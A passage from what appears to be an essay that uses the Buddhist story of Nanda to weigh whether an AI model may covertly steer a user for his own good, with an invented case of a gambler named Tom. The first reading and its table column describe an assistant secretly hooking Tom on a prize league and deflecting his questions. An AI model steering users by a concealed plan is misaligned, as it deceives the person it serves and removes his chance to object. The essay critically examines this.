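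The story also doesn't show how often the method succeeds. It records one success and no failures, but storytellers would have had little reason to preserve an account of a monk who died still hoping for nymphs. A defender can reply that researchers could run trials instead of relying on stories. Volunteers could even agree beforehand not to know which method they will get, as patients do in placebo trials. But if such trials went well, their results would justify allowing the method, and the story would have supplied only the idea.

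The last difference is that other monks knew about Nanda's bargain and could challenge it, while a conversation with a chatbot is private unless the user shares it. Showing it to a friend, or having the company keep records for inspectors, doesn't help much if the words look innocent and the purpose behind them is hidden.

The user's adviser may change from one month to the next. In Klenk's example of a woman who confides in a chatbot, the chatbot became forgetful and shallow for a while, then recovered after a fix. If a similar update came after an assistant had aroused a new craving in a user but before the assistant had removed it, the user would be left with that craving, like Nanda in canto 11, but with no Ānanda to notice.

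### Three readings of the precedent

The broadest reading of the story allows any benevolent and competent agent to steer people as the Buddha did. Reeves gives this some support when he urges ordinary people to imitate skilful means, though he has in mind helpers who know the person they are helping. But the agent has to judge its own benevolence and competence. Laukkonen and colleagues describe a dangerous stage in which an AI system surpasses people at many tasks but has a poor sense of its own limits. Such a system would be especially likely to conclude that it was benevolent and competent enough to steer people.

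A stricter reader would allow only an awakened teacher to use this method. This reading fits the texts best, because the Buddha's excuse in them is largely that he is a Buddha, and it agrees with the restriction in the *Upāyakauśalya Sūtra*.

Could a machine ever count as awakened? Travagnin mentions Masahiro Mori's view that Buddha-nature pervades everything, including AI. But Buddhists usually understand Buddha-nature as the potential to become a buddha, which Nanda had even while he was pining for Sundarī, so having it would not make a machine awakened. Laukkonen and colleagues think a system could act wisely without any experience of awakening. Perhaps, but good scores on tests of how it handles harmful requests would not show that it had the Buddha's insight into a particular person. For now, this reading amounts to a ban on hidden steering by AI. It should also make people wary of human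 teachers, since a student has no reliable way to recognise an awakened one.

The remaining possibility is to borrow only parts of the method, such as an incentive that the user knows about and can decline. This reading is the easiest to defend, but it leaves open which parts to take. The promise only kept Nanda in the order, and hardly anyone would want an assistant to copy the shaming by telling a user's friends about his bets. An incentive alone would gain time, but the assistant would still need a way to use that time.

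This reading also relies less on the Buddha's example than it seems to. If a user knows what an incentive is for and has agreed to it, his agreement justifies it, with or without the story of Nanda.

### A user who gambles

An invented case makes the differences clearer. Tom, who is saving for a flat with his girlfriend, bets on football most nights and has lost £4,000 since January. He asks his AI assistant to help him stop.

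The closest thing to the nymphs would be a prize that Tom wants more than any single bet but can win only by not betting. Suppose an online league has 50,000 players predict match results all season, pays the winner £10,000 and disqualifies anyone who places a bet. The assistant could play the Buddha's part by getting Tom excited about the prize. When he had not bet for some months, it could play Ānanda's part by pointing out that his chance of winning, if equal to everyone else's, is worth 20 pence.

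| | Any benevolent, competent agent may steer | Only an awakened teacher may steer | Only parts of the method are acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assistant does | Gets Tom hooked on the league, then tries to cool his interest | Explains the odds, helps him block betting sites and looks for a counsellor with him | Gives the same practical help and offers a fixed reward for each week without a bet |
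| What it discloses | The prize and the rule against betting, but not the plan | That it is software, cannot read his mind and may be wrong about what will help | What the reward is for, who pays, when it ends and that its effect may fade |
| If Tom asks for Saturday's odds | Changes the subject to the league | Reminds him of his request and lets him decide | Reminds him of any waiting period he agreed to, which he can cancel |

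The league might stop Tom losing money, and he might well be grateful if he later found out about the plan. But he would also be spending every evening on football results, which is much of what he enjoyed about betting. If he were still interested when the season ended, he would know more about the teams than ever, and the bookmaker's would be the only place to use that knowledge. Because he would not know the assistant had a plan, he could not warn it that the plan was failing.

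An assistant that leaves hidden steering to awakened teachers avoids this and can still help a good deal. But practical help may not be enough for someone who wants to stop gambling in the morning and wants to bet in the evening. If a trick would have saved Tom's money and openness does not, the assistant's refusal to trick him leaves him worse off, and a defender of the stricter reading should admit that.

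The open reward is meant for that evening. Payments for staying off drugs work fairly well while they last, though Tom's case would need its own evidence. The reward should be a fixed sum or voucher. Some drug clinics use prize draws, but a draw is a small gamble and so unsuitable for a gambler. The assistant would also need to see Tom's bank payments, and it should ask his permission for that separately.

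Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues suggest judging an assistant by whether it builds the skills a person needs to manage without it or becomes a crutch. By this test, a month without bets while Tom still receives rewards is a weaker sign of success than a month without bets after he has stopped using the assistant.

If Tom had never asked for help, the broadest reading would still allow the assistant to draw him into the league for his own good. Under either of the other readings, the assistant could mention that he seems to be losing a lot and ask whether he wants to do something about it, but it would drop the plan if he said no.

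This affects his girlfriend too, because some of the lost money may be hers. The assistant should not contact her without his permission, but it can suggest that he tell her about the betting and show her the terms of the reward. She might notice that the reward is too small to matter, or that he has started betting in cash.
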